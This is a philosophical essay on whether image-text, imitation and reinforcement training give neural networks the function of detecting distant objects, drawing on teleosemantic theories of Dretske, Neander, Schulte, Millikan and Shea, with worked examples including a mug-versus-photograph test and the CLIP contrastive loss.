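# Whether image-text, robotic and reward-based training give AI systems the function of detecting things in the world

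## What it means for a system to have the function of detecting something distant

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes one thing represent another. On these theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, in the sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart. Functions of this kind come from a history of selection or learning. Philosophers developed the idea in the 1980s with animals in mind. More recently, some have applied it to artificial neural networks, whose training gives them a history of their own.

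Language models learn from text, while other networks learn from captioned photographs, video, recordings of people steering robot arms, or rewards for completing tasks. If functions come from history, these different histories may give networks different functions, and their internal states may represent different things even where the networks behave alike. A system trained only to predict text may represent nothing beyond text. It is an open question whether other kinds of training give internal states the function of detecting objects and properties out in the world, and the answer depends largely on what a detection function is.

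### One activation and its many causes

A mug stands on a table in front of a camera. Light bounces off the mug into the lens, and the sensor converts the light into an array of pixel values. A network then uses the array to compute an internal number called an activation. Suppose this activation is high when a mug is in view and low otherwise.

mug → reflected light → pixel array → activation

Philosophers call things out in the world, like the mug, distal, and things at or near the system's input, like the light and the pixel array, proximal. The activation that most people would call a mug detector also correlates with a certain pattern of light and, even more closely, with a certain family of pixel arrays, since the network receives only pixels. A good photograph of a mug held up to the lens raises the activation by producing the right light and pixels, even with no mug present. So correlation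 alone gives no reason to say that the activation represents the mug, and if the strongest correlation settled what it represents, it would represent the pixel array. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, raise an objection of this sort (the "wrong distality attribution problem") against recent theories that explain content in terms of information.

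Correlation also cannot account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows this in the usual way, with a deliberately crude causal theory on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that she usually forms about cats. On the crude theory, her belief cannot have been about cats, because a fox caused it. It must have been about cats-or-small-foxes all along, so she was right. Likewise, if a sugar bowl with a handle triggers the network's activation, the activation represents mug-or-sugar-bowl and is not mistaken.

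### What a history adds

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. The common explanation is historical. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise. A selected-effects function is an effect that explains, through past selection or learning, why the item that produces it is there. For physiology, the philosopher Karen Neander in 1991 defined an organ's function as what organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of an organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ.

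An item can have a function in this sense and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. This holds even when failure is normal. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising anything, but their function is still fertilisation. Calling the gland defective is a descriptive claim that compares it with its history, and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

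A detection function is the selected-effects function of going into a certain state in response to a certain thing. If the mug activation has the function of responding to mugs, it fails when its value is low with a mug in plain view or high in front of the sugar bowl. Having once caused the activation is no longer enough to make the sugar bowl part of its content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals on which learning within one lifetime, as well as evolution, can establish functions. Among them, Fred Dretske appeals to conditioning, and Justin Garson suggests that it is enough for some items to persist while others drop out, without any copying. Nicholas Shea's theory also relaxes the evolutionary requirements, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents it as a useful response for systems that did not evolve. Training is an obvious candidate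 for a process that could establish functions without evolution.

On the standard theories, a system's functions depend on its history, so a perfect copy without that history lacks them. In a well-known thought experiment, particles collide by accident and form Swampman, a perfect physical replica of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart, but because Swampman has no history, these theories imply that his parts have no functions and his brain states have no content. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained mug network, the copy would behave identically but would not have the function of detecting anything. Some philosophers find results like this unacceptable and define functions without appeal to past selection. On their definitions, the differences between training regimes will matter much less.

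### From functions to content

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, builds his version of the theory from alarm calls. Vervet monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down, respectively. One monkey produces the call, and the monkey that responds is its consumer, which uses the signal to produce behaviour. On Papineau's account, a call means "eagle" because looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle, whatever caused the monkey to call.

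In general, if a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving some end E and responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. The producer and consumer can be parts of one animal, and presumably of one machine. If the mug activation drives a robot's gripper, R is the activation, B is closing the gripper, E is getting hold of a mug, and C is that a mug is where the gripper closes.

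This allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Suppose (Papineau does not claim that it is true) that clouds and aeroplanes prompt the great majority of monkeys' eagle calls. Calling readily can still be useful, because looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. Only the calls that coincided with eagles helped the monkeys, and those calls explain why the practice survived, so the call still means "eagle".

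Other teleosemanticists begin from the input. On their view, called informational teleosemantics, a state's content is what it has the function of responding to or carrying information about. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and suitable background circumstances, the probability that the condition obtains is one, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it, which is how Dretske explains how misrepresentation is possible. Neander appeals to causal responses instead. On her version, a visual state represents red if the system has the function of producing that state in response to red.

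The approaches disagree about what a frog's brain state represents when the frog snaps at a passing speck. Papineau takes it to represent a flying insect, since the specific job of the system it guides is to catch insects. Neander takes it to represent something small, dark and moving, since the frog's visual system is causally sensitive to those features. The choice of approach could matter quite a lot for networks, because two networks might respond to mugs in exactly the same way on the input side, while the consumer in one turns the activation into a caption and the consumer in the other turns it into a grasp.

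### The distality problem

Selected-effects functions make error possible, but they do not by themselves determine which link in the causal chain a state has the function of detecting. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of cells in a toad's midbrain that become active in response to worms. Between the worm and the cells come a stream of photons, a worm-shaped impression on the retina and activity in the optic nerve. Selection favoured a mechanism that activates these cells in response to worms. It also favoured a mechanism that activates them in response to worm-shaped retinal impressions, because that is how the toad responds to worms. The same history supports both descriptions of the function. Similarly, in the mug case, any training that made the activation respond to mugs did so by making it respond to pixel arrays. The distality problem is to explain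 why the activation nonetheless represents the mug, if it does.

How we describe a system's function determines what counts as a mistake. Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which steer it down towards sediment with little oxygen, where it can survive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead the bacteria up to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-poor sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. A second sense organ would not obviously settle which function they have, since one could still say that the state indicates that either the magnetic cue or the other cue is present. There is little dispute that human perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) treats this as a basic fact,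 and people do act on distant objects, as when they walk across a room to sit on a chair. The disagreement is over what explains it, and the candidates include perceptual constancies, the capacity to learn new cues, and an asymmetry between means and ends in selection. There is no such agreement about what a network's states represent, and in some networks they may represent only pixel arrays.

Garson separates this question from what philosophers call the vertical problem. Two people can agree that the toad's cells represent the worm and still disagree about whether they represent it as a worm, as food, or as a small elongated object moving along its longest axis. Similarly, an activation could be about the mug on the table but represent it only as a graspable cylinder. That content would still be distal, though less interesting than "mug".

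### Three training signals

A network's parameters are the numerical strengths of its connections. They usually start out more or less random and change during training. A training signal is the quantity that determines how they change. Three training signals are especially common.

Language models begin with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each position in a recorded text, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe it, the model estimates a probability for every possible next token, and training makes the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is

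−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in the recorded text, x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and p is the probability the model assigns to xₜ given those earlier tokens. If the text is "the mug fell and broke" and the model gives "broke" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

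In imitation learning, somebody records a demonstrator doing a task, and a policy, which is a learned mapping from observations to actions, learns to reproduce the recorded actions. A common form of the loss is

−log p(aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the observation at time t, say the camera image, aₜ is the action that the demonstrator took at that moment, say moving the gripper two centimetres to the left, and p is the probability that the policy gives to that action given that observation. This is nearly the same formula as before, with an image in place of the preceding text and a motor command in place of the next word.

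In reinforcement learning the system acts for itself, and training aims to increase the expected return

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

where rₜ is the reward after the system's action at step t, n is the number of steps in an attempt, and E stands for the average over many attempts, weighted by how likely each course of events is when the current policy chooses the actions. If the only reward is 1 for a mug in the air at the end, and the robot manages this in three attempts out of ten, the expected return is 0.3.

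Gradient descent uses such a number to change the network. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. With rewards, the program usually can't calculate this step directly, because it has no formula for how a table and a mug will react. A common method is to let the system try actions and then adjust the parameters so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable and the rest less so. Both methods tend to preserve or strengthen connections that helped. An activation that rises for mugs exists at the end of training largely because earlier versions of it improved the loss or reward.

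We should therefore look at what the number depends on. In next-token prediction, it depends on the model's probabilities and the recorded text, so a mug can affect it only by having once affected what somebody wrote. In imitation learning, a real mug in front of the demonstrator shaped both the image and the action, but smashing the mug after the recording wouldn't change the loss. With a reward for lifting the mug, the mug has to be there during the attempt. If a flat photograph on the table produces the same pixels, the policy will make the same grasp but get no reward, provided that the reward really does track lifting, which some sensor or program has to check.

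### Butlin's argument about language models

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) is sceptical that systems that only predict text can represent the things the text describes. On his view, a descriptive representation has the function of conveying or storing information about some state of affairs. Parts of a system get such functions from what the whole system is supposed to do. They carry information about a condition because sensitivity to that condition helps the system succeed. The language model GPT-3 has the function of producing likely continuations of text, so it needs information about which words occur, in what order, and what tends to follow them. Butlin therefore concludes that it can represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes.

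Butlin considers the objection that GPT-3 answers trivia questions fairly well, getting 64.3 per cent right on one test without helpful context. He replies that likely word sequences correlate with facts, so the model may represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common without representing anything about kings, and one would expect it to repeat popular misconceptions. This is the distality problem again, with text in place of the pixel array. The point about misconceptions has some force as an argument about function, because next-token training favours the answer that matches popular text when that text conflicts with the facts. It is less decisive about content, since a person can represent kings and still repeat a popular error about them.

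He also considers the reply that people use GPT-3 for many non-linguistic purposes. He distinguishes an artefact's proper function, which is what it was intended to do and what guided its making and shaped its form, from an expedient function, which is a use somebody later finds for it. He holds that only proper functions fix content. This seems right if content depends on history at all. For example, using a dictionary as a doorstop does not make holding doors open its proper function.

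The step most open to challenge is the one from the task to the information the task requires. Some philosophers think text prediction can suffice. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a weight configuration gets its function simply from its role in minimising the loss. Butlin could accept that this gives the configuration some function, but ask why that function should concern mugs and not sentences about mugs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a further problem with indirect links. An internal state might correlate with the word "coconut", and the word with coconuts, but people constantly talk about coconuts that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so the word correlates poorly with the thing. Light from a mug is a much better guide to whether there is a mug.

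A different training history would have to supply more than better inputs. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises Coelho Mollo and Millière as holding that an internal state is about something outside language when it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and has a selection history that gives it the function of carrying that information. A camera helps with the relation but does not settle the function, because training may have kept the activation for a task in which success depends only on pixels and captions. A world-involving function, as they call it, would help, because its success conditions depend on how things are outside language. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière seem sympathetic to the view that models trained only to predict text lack such functions.

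Butlin thinks that a chatbot designed to diagnose patients could represent rashes, even though it takes in and produces only text, because it succeeds only if its diagnosis fits the patient's condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that neither training on images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for connecting internal states to the world. Assessing any training regime therefore requires establishing whether states that tracked the mug lasted because they tracked the mug or because they tracked something nearer that worked just as well for the training signal.

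Having the function of detecting something distant is not enough for having a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not asking whether the models they discuss understand anything, and they think it improbable that grounded internal states are enough for understanding, agency or knowledge. Papineau argues that unconscious states can represent in the fullest sense, and that being conscious is not what makes conscious states represent. Some teleosemantic theories appear to attribute representations to plants and bacteria, which critics such as Tyler Burge regard as a reason to reject those theories. But someone who accepts the attributions need not think that bacteria understand or feel anything.

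## What a history of selection or learning must contain

Every trained network has a history, and so does the bacterium with the magnets, but Dretske thought that nothing in the bacterium's history determines what its magnets indicate. Teleosemanticists disagree about what would determine it. Some require a certain kind of detecting mechanism, and others require a certain kind of success. A network could therefore meet one philosopher's conditions and fail another's.

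### Several routes to one cause

In 1986 Dretske traced the bacterium's problem to its having only one way of detecting what it needs. An animal that can both see and hear rattlesnakes has two ways of detecting them, and either a visual or an auditory impression of a snake is enough to trigger the same internal state, R. As Garson reconstructs the argument, R is not about the visual impression, because the auditory one triggers it just as well, and it is not about the auditory impression for the same reason. The snake is the only candidate that isn't arbitrary. So for R to be about the snake, the animal needs a mechanism that turns many different sensory inputs into one internal state.

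R's content could still be "this sight or that sound". Dretske's answer was that some animals keep learning. A kangaroo rat, for example, might learn to treat a smell as another sign of snakes. The list of stimuli that trigger R is finite at any moment but can always grow, so R can represent the snake throughout, but not any fixed list of stimuli.

Garson rejects the suggestion that R's content changes whenever the list changes. He argues that contents should mirror functions, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of producing R in response to one particular list. Its function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli learning recruits. This deals with the changing lists, but it doesn't obviously show that R represents the snake, because "a stimulus that learning has recruited" still describes something at the rat's sense organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy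 calls it controversial whether a capacity to learn would solve the distality problem.

The encyclopedia also points to the awkward consequence that innate perception can never be mistaken if only creatures that learn can misrepresent. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement, although he still held that it is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. On this later view, learning puts a state in control of some behaviour because of what the state indicates. If training connected the mug activation to a robot's gripper because the activation indicated mugs, then what the activation indicates helps explain why the gripper closes now. Butlin applies this idea to agents trained by reward.

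Many networks fit Dretske's 1986 proposal awkwardly. During training, new patterns keep becoming triggers for the mug activation, much as new smells do for the rat. When engineers stop training and freeze the parameters, the enormous set of pixel arrays that raise the activation becomes fixed. A defender of the proposal could answer that functions depend on history, and that the activation acquired its function while it could still gain new triggers. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the content of a frozen network depend on an ability to acquire triggers that the network no longer has.

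### Responding to one property and not another

A worm that makes a toad's cells fire has many properties, and Neander needs to say which of them the cells respond to. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out her counterfactual test. An event causes a state in virtue of having property D, and not in virtue of having property Q, if three things are true:

- the event causes the state;
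- the state would still have occurred if the event had been D but not Q;
- the state would not have occurred if the event had been Q but not D.

A small, elongated strip of cardboard moving along its own length sets off the toad's cells, but food without that shape and motion does not. So the cells respond to the shape and motion, not to whether something is food.

None of this excludes the light, and Neander accepts that the visual system has the function of responding to it too. She chooses between the candidates by an asymmetry in information. On her account, the retinal impression carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the retinal impression. When two candidates are related in this way, she takes the more distant one to be the content.

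Garson reports Schulte's counterexample to Neander's rule, in which certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolve to snap only at the red ones because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium and not the reverse, so the rule makes the toad's state represent potassium, whereas Neander wants such states to represent visible surface properties. A network trained to pick out ripe fruit by its colour would raise the same difficulty, since the rule might make the network's state represent the sugar inside rather than the colour.

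### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte keeps the core of Neander's theory and adds a requirement taken partly from the psychology of perception. A perceptual state has distal content only if it comes from a constancy mechanism, which keeps the response to a distal property stable while the proximal input varies. An object one centimetre high takes up about 2 degrees of a toad's visual field at a distance and 32 degrees close up, but the toad's visual system produces the same activation. The object is present in all the normal cases, although no single retinal pattern is common to them.

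Constancy alone doesn't rule out disjunctive contents, since one could still say that the activation represents "the small retinal pattern or the large one or any in between". Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several are equally natural, it represents the most immediate of them, which makes the content the red speck rather than the potassium.

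Balthazar argues that a constancy mechanism is not enough, because the proximal input must also have varied during the history that conferred the function. Animals might be able to track a surface colour through changes in lighting even though their ancestors lived under light that never changed. Every detection that helped those ancestors went through the same incoming light, so the light was as constant a cause as the colour, and the capacity for constancy played no part in the selection. The same condition matters for training. If a network's training photographs all showed mugs at one distance under one lamp, its later success with other distances and lamps would come too late to give it the function of detecting mugs, at least on this account.

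One of Garson's three objections to Schulte's theory is that constancy mechanisms are only a special case of what Dretske described. These mechanisms turn many inputs into one state, but only within a single sense, whereas a rat's state may respond to a snake that it sees, hears or touches. Schulte defends the constancy requirement with the same argument Dretske gave for the broader one, so Garson thinks the restriction lacks support. Schulte could reply that he only set out to explain sensory perception. Garson answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal.

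He also calls the naturalness condition ad hoc. It gets the right result by ruling out the disjunctive contents, while Dretske only had to observe that some animals keep learning. Finally, he objects that the immediacy condition, which selects between red and rich in potassium, solves the vertical problem but not the distality problem. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and argues against the Dretskean alternative.

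I think the dispute over generality matters less for networks than it seems to, because training on varied photographs could in principle provide the variation that both philosophers want. Frozen parameters matter more, because they are a problem for Dretske's open-ended learning but not for Schulte, who only needs the constancy to have been operating when the function arose. We would need experiments to find out whether networks actually acquire constancies.

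### The objection from colour constancy

Balthazar argues that even a working constancy mechanism leaves the distality problem unsolved. In his example, a white surface sits beside a grey one. The white surface reflects all the light that falls on it (a reflectance of 1), and the grey one reflects half (0.5). The intensity that reaches the eye is reflectance multiplied by illumination. With an illumination of 6, the eye receives 6 from the white surface and 3 from the grey. If the illumination halves, it receives 3 and 1.5, so the intensity from the white surface is now the same as the intensity from the grey one before.

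A visual system that relied on absolute intensities would register the white surface as grey under the dimmer lamp. Balthazar considers a simple constancy mechanism that treats the brightest region as white and scales the others accordingly. The white surface is the brightest region under both lamps, so the system responds to it in the same way. But a proximal property also stays the same, since the light from that surface is still the most intense light reaching the eye. This property is present in every normal case, and the system responds because of it. The system therefore has just as much of a function to respond to this property as to respond to whiteness.

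When the lighting is uneven, the white surface may not be the brightest region. If the white surface gets an illumination of 3 and the grey surface 9, the intensities at the eye are 3 and 4.5, and the system responds to the grey surface as if it were white. This is an error if the system's state represents whiteness, but not if it represents the brightest region.

Schulte could reply that "being the brightest region" is a complicated relation and that whiteness is a more natural property. Balthazar doubts both claims. Some relations, such as distance in space, are standard examples of natural properties, and the physical basis of colour is also relational, because an electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy matches the energy gap between the electron's orbital and a vacant one. One could instead identify colour with a surface's disposition to reflect light, but many different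 physical structures underlie that disposition, so it may be disjunctive.

This objection applies to networks almost unchanged. A frozen network computes the mug activation from the pixel array, so (leaving aside any randomness in the computation) there is always some property of the array that is present exactly when the activation is high. Constancy makes that property more complicated but can't remove it, so answering the objection depends on whether being a mug is more natural than having a pixel array of that kind. Being a mug is quite plausibly more natural if the network recognises mugs from any angle in any light, but much less plausibly so if it relies on a curved edge next to a straight one.

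### What the state is good for

Millikan avoids much of this by asking, much as Papineau does, what must be true for the consumer to do its job. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a beaver's tail splash means danger at that place and time, because danger was present when diving for cover helped other beavers survive. Millikan calls such conditions Normal, with a capital N, even if they were rare.

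The same reasoning implies that the frog's visual state has distal content, without appealing to constancies or learning. The system that darts out the frog's tongue has the function of feeding the frog. Light and retinal images can't feed it, so the state has to correspond to food for the system to perform its function.

Other conditions, such as oxygen and gravity, also had to be present. Some interpreters exclude them by counting only conditions that do not normally hold when the state is absent. Neander raised a harder case. An infected fly won't nourish the frog, and a nearby crow may kill it, so on this theory the state should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive nothing that carries information about infections or crows in this way, so the visual system can't have the function of producing states that correspond to them. The reply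 is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on inputs, when the theory's advantage was that it didn't have to.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the kimu, show how far content can differ from what a system detects. A mutation gives some kimu a state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. The mutation spreads solely because it keeps them out of the valley, where predators hunt at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place free of predators, but Pietroski thinks it plainly represents red. The same question could arise for a robot. Suppose every heavy box in its training had a red label, and it was rewarded for leaving heavy boxes alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that stops its arm represents heaviness, and on Neander's it represents something red.

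Millikan's approach probably makes it easiest for a robot that has to pick things up to qualify as having the function of detecting them, but it does not make this easy for every network. A frog has to eat, whereas a network trained to reproduce captions only has to match the caption. If its later layers succeed whenever the recorded caption contains the word "mug", their success may depend on the caption and not on any mug.

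### Outcomes that learning makes stable

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the outcomes that a whole system produces. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if it meets two requirements. First, the system must produce it robustly, meaning in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of relevant external conditions. Second, either a history that has stabilised the outcome or somebody's design must explain why the system produces it. Shea recognises three stabilising histories: evolution, learning with feedback, and contribution to the survival of an individual organism.

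Two inputs can differ and still be of the same type. A mechanism that reacts to both 20°C and 19.5°C is responding to one type of input, while one that reacts to both a temperature and an increase in light is responding to two. By that standard, views of a mug from above and from the side would presumably count as different types of input, but two photographs that differ in a few pixels would not.

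A toy vehicle shows how contents follow from task functions. It runs along a line and stops at a power source at position 10. An internal register, r, correlates with its position, and δ is the difference 10 − r. At position 4, δ is 6 and the wheels drive forward. If somebody pushes the vehicle to position 13, δ is −3 and it reverses. Suppose the target value was random at first and became fixed at 10 when the vehicle reached the power source by chance. Learning has then stabilised the outcome of reaching the power source, and r's correlation with position helps explain how the vehicle achieves it, so r represents position. If a fault raises r by 3, the vehicle stops at position 7, and the misrepresentation explains why it fails to reach the power source.

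Shea also argues that the step that counts in a chain of effects is the one that directly explains why the behaviour persists. When a macaque picks up a grape, getting the grape explains this directly, while the arm movement does so only indirectly. This criterion favours distal outcomes wherever the feedback depends on them. In prediction training, though, the program compares the network's output with a record, so training seems to directly stabilise agreement with the record.

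Two details of his account restrict it further. The survival clause covers only organisms, so a chatbot does not acquire functions under it just by staying in use. A person who picks up a behaviour only by watching others has not acquired it through feedback, although cultural evolution may have stabilised the behaviour in the group. Something similar may be true of a policy that copies demonstrations.

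Shea counts the products of intentional design as having task functions, so a network that engineers build to find mugs would have the function of finding them by design. But he sets these functions aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on what the designers have in mind. They also can't help much in comparing training regimes, because two teams could intend the same thing and use very different training signals.

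### Does gradient descent count as selection?

All of this assumes that training is the right kind of history to confer functions. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats gradient descent as the same process wherever the labels come from. On that view, if gradient descent can confer functions at all, it can presumably do so in every training regime that uses it, though the functions it confers will differ between regimes.

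On Millikan's original theory, an item has a function because its ancestors did something that led to copies of them. One doubt about whether training can give AI systems functions is that it usually modifies a single network, so nothing reproduces. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement of reproduction and counts differential retention as enough. Training keeps some connections strong and lets others weaken, which looks like differential retention.

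The history must still involve a population. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines one as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. The connections in a network arguably qualify. With the usual loss for choosing among answers, the error signal for the correct answer is the gap between 1 and the probability the network gives it. If one group of connections raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and there is much less pressure on every other connection to help with that example. So a group that detects mugs well makes it harder for a competing group to become established. However, training usually changes the strength of connections without removing them, and it is unclear whether a connection that goes from weak to strong has been retained or simply altered.

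Another way of acquiring functions needs no population. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses Millikan's idea that new traits can derive functions from those of the mechanism that produced them, and notes that Garson concedes this may work for traits acquired within a lifetime. A network's states might likewise derive functions from those of the training program. Shea points out that such derived functions can be very unspecific. For instance, the evolved function of classical conditioning is only to track something useful that correlates with patterns in the input. The function of lowering the loss is about as unspecific, and wouldn't by itself determine whether a network's state has the function of detecting mugs or pixels.

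*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training differs crucially from natural selection because mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. This seems to me a weak reason to deny that networks have functions. An item has a selected-effects function only if one of its effects explains why it is there, and an effect can explain that whether or not the variation was blind. Animal learning isn't blind either. Shea allows that coming close to an outcome can make an animal more likely to achieve it next time, and that a single episode is sometimes enough. He counts both as learning with feedback.

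Gradient descent probably counts as a suitable history on Shea's account and on Garson's, though with some doubt about populations on Garson's. It counts much less clearly on an account that requires reproduction. A subtler worry is that a gradient measures what a small change to a weight *would* do to the loss, so the weight changes because of an effect it has not yet had. Shea rejects forward-looking functions, partly because an output might have too many effects in different circumstances. But a gradient describes only how the present network does on particular examples. And over thousands of steps, a weight keeps its value partly because the network did well on those examples with that value.

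### A test with a mug and a photograph

None of these philosophers gives an easy way to compare training regimes, so I use a test devised for this report. The test is whether the training signal would have been different if the system's input had been the same but the thing in the world had been different when the training data or the reward was produced.

Suppose a robot's front camera shows what looks like a mug. In nine out of ten training attempts, there is a real mug on the table. In the tenth, there is a photograph of a mug, placed so that the front camera produces exactly the same pixels. A side camera produces different images in the two cases, because it shows the photograph as a thin sheet. The robot receives a reward of +1 for grasping if there is a mug, −1 for grasping if there is a photograph, and 0 for not grasping.

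| Policy | Real mug (probability 0.9) | Photograph (probability 0.1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the front camera only, and grasp | +1 | −1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Use both cameras, and grasp only real mugs | +1 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the front image held fixed, swapping the mug for the photograph changes the reward for grasping from +1 to −1, so the answer to the test is yes. A policy that tells them apart gets 0.1 more reward per attempt, on average, than one that does not. If the reward also included a penalty for the time or energy used by checking the side camera, and that penalty were larger than 0.1 per attempt, training would favour ignoring the camera.

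Now train a network on the same images to predict captions. If the person writing them puts "a mug" in both cases, swapping the mug for the photograph changes nothing. A network that uses only the front camera can predict every caption perfectly, and the advantage of telling the two apart is 0. If the writer puts "a photograph of a mug" where appropriate, the answer changes. From the front camera alone, the best a network can do is to give the two captions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its average loss is then

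−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 ≈ 0.33

With both cameras the loss can fall to 0, so the caption training favours telling them apart by about 0.33. This figure is on a different scale from the reward, so it does not mean that a system learns the difference better from captions than from grasping. The photograph now affects the training signal, but only because the writer noticed it and thought it worth mentioning.

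Making the reward depend on whether there is a mug is not enough to produce a better detector. Without a side camera, the robot could not use that dependence and would keep grasping for an average reward of 0.8. The difference in reward must also occur during training. If a fraction q of the attempts involve photographs, and q is at most a half, the advantage of using both cameras is q. With no photographs the advantage is 0, even though grasping at one would have earned −1.

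The theories disagree about that last case. If a network has never been shown a photograph, its training has not required it to distinguish mugs from things that look like mugs from the front, and Neander could say that it responds only to the look. For Millikan, the state can still represent a mug because the mug explains why the grasps succeeded, even though a photograph would fool the network straight away. Papineau should agree with her, since he also fixes content by what the consumer does with a state. The yes-or-no answer therefore matters more for consumer-based theories, and the size of the advantage matters more for theories that fix content by the input.

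The case that a state has the function of detecting mugs is weaker if training did not distinguish mugs from photographs of mugs. If both were captioned "a mug", a state that responds to both does everything the training signal rewards, and it is hard to see how training could have given it the function of responding to mugs in particular.

Even the most favourable result doesn't solve the distality problem. The successful two-camera policy closes the gripper on a particular set of pairs of pixel arrays. A detector of exactly those pairs also earns 0.9, since it is the same network under another description, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either description. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) cites an objection from Jerry Fodor with the same structure: if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, detecting flies and detecting small, dark flying things seem to be the same function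 as far as biology is concerned.

Adding sensors would not settle whether the network detects mugs or patterns in its inputs. A good enough plastic replica might look like a mug to both cameras, and a sensor in the gripper could then reveal it by its weight. But there would then be a new list, with each item combining a pair of images and a weight reading, and a detector of the items on that list would earn as much reward as a detector of mugs. To choose between these descriptions, we need a theory of content. Schulte can say that being a mug is a more natural property than being on the list. Millikan can say that the images alone don't produce a successful grasp, since a robot that received the right images in front of an empty table would close its gripper on air and earn no reward. Someone who accepts neither answer can still describe the network as a detector of pixel patterns without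 contradicting anything in its training record.

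## Training on paired images and text

Engineers use captions like those in the mug test on a much larger scale. The internet holds hundreds of millions of images with accompanying text, and there are two common ways to train on them. Engineers either train a pair of networks to match images with their text, or feed images into a language model and train it to produce the text. In both cases the training signal comes from recorded text and doesn't depend on a robot gripping a mug. If a network trained this way acquires the function of detecting mugs, it does so through what people photograph and what they write about it.

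### Matching images to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, the best-known model trained to match images with text, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching public internet sources for text that contained any of 500,000 queries. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because the text that accompanies images varies so widely. Training it to predict only which whole caption belonged to which image was much more efficient.

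This is contrastive training, and one step of it goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of N image-caption pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It multiplies these similarities by a scale factor that is itself learned. The result is an N × N table with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches everywhere else.
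4. The program computes a loss that is low only if each true pair scores well above the mismatches in its row and column, and gradient descent adjusts both encoders to reduce it.

The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between image i and caption j. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i.

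Suppose a batch has only three pairs, with these scaled similarities:

| | "my new mug" | "the dog at the beach" | "bike for sale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a mug | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Photo of a dog | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Photo of a bike | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In the first row, the correct caption gets a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e³) ≈ 0.84, for a loss of about 0.17. In the first column, the correct photo gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.87, for a loss of about 0.14. The average loss over the three rows and three columns is about 0.08. If all the entries were equal, as they roughly are before training, each probability would be a third and the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10.

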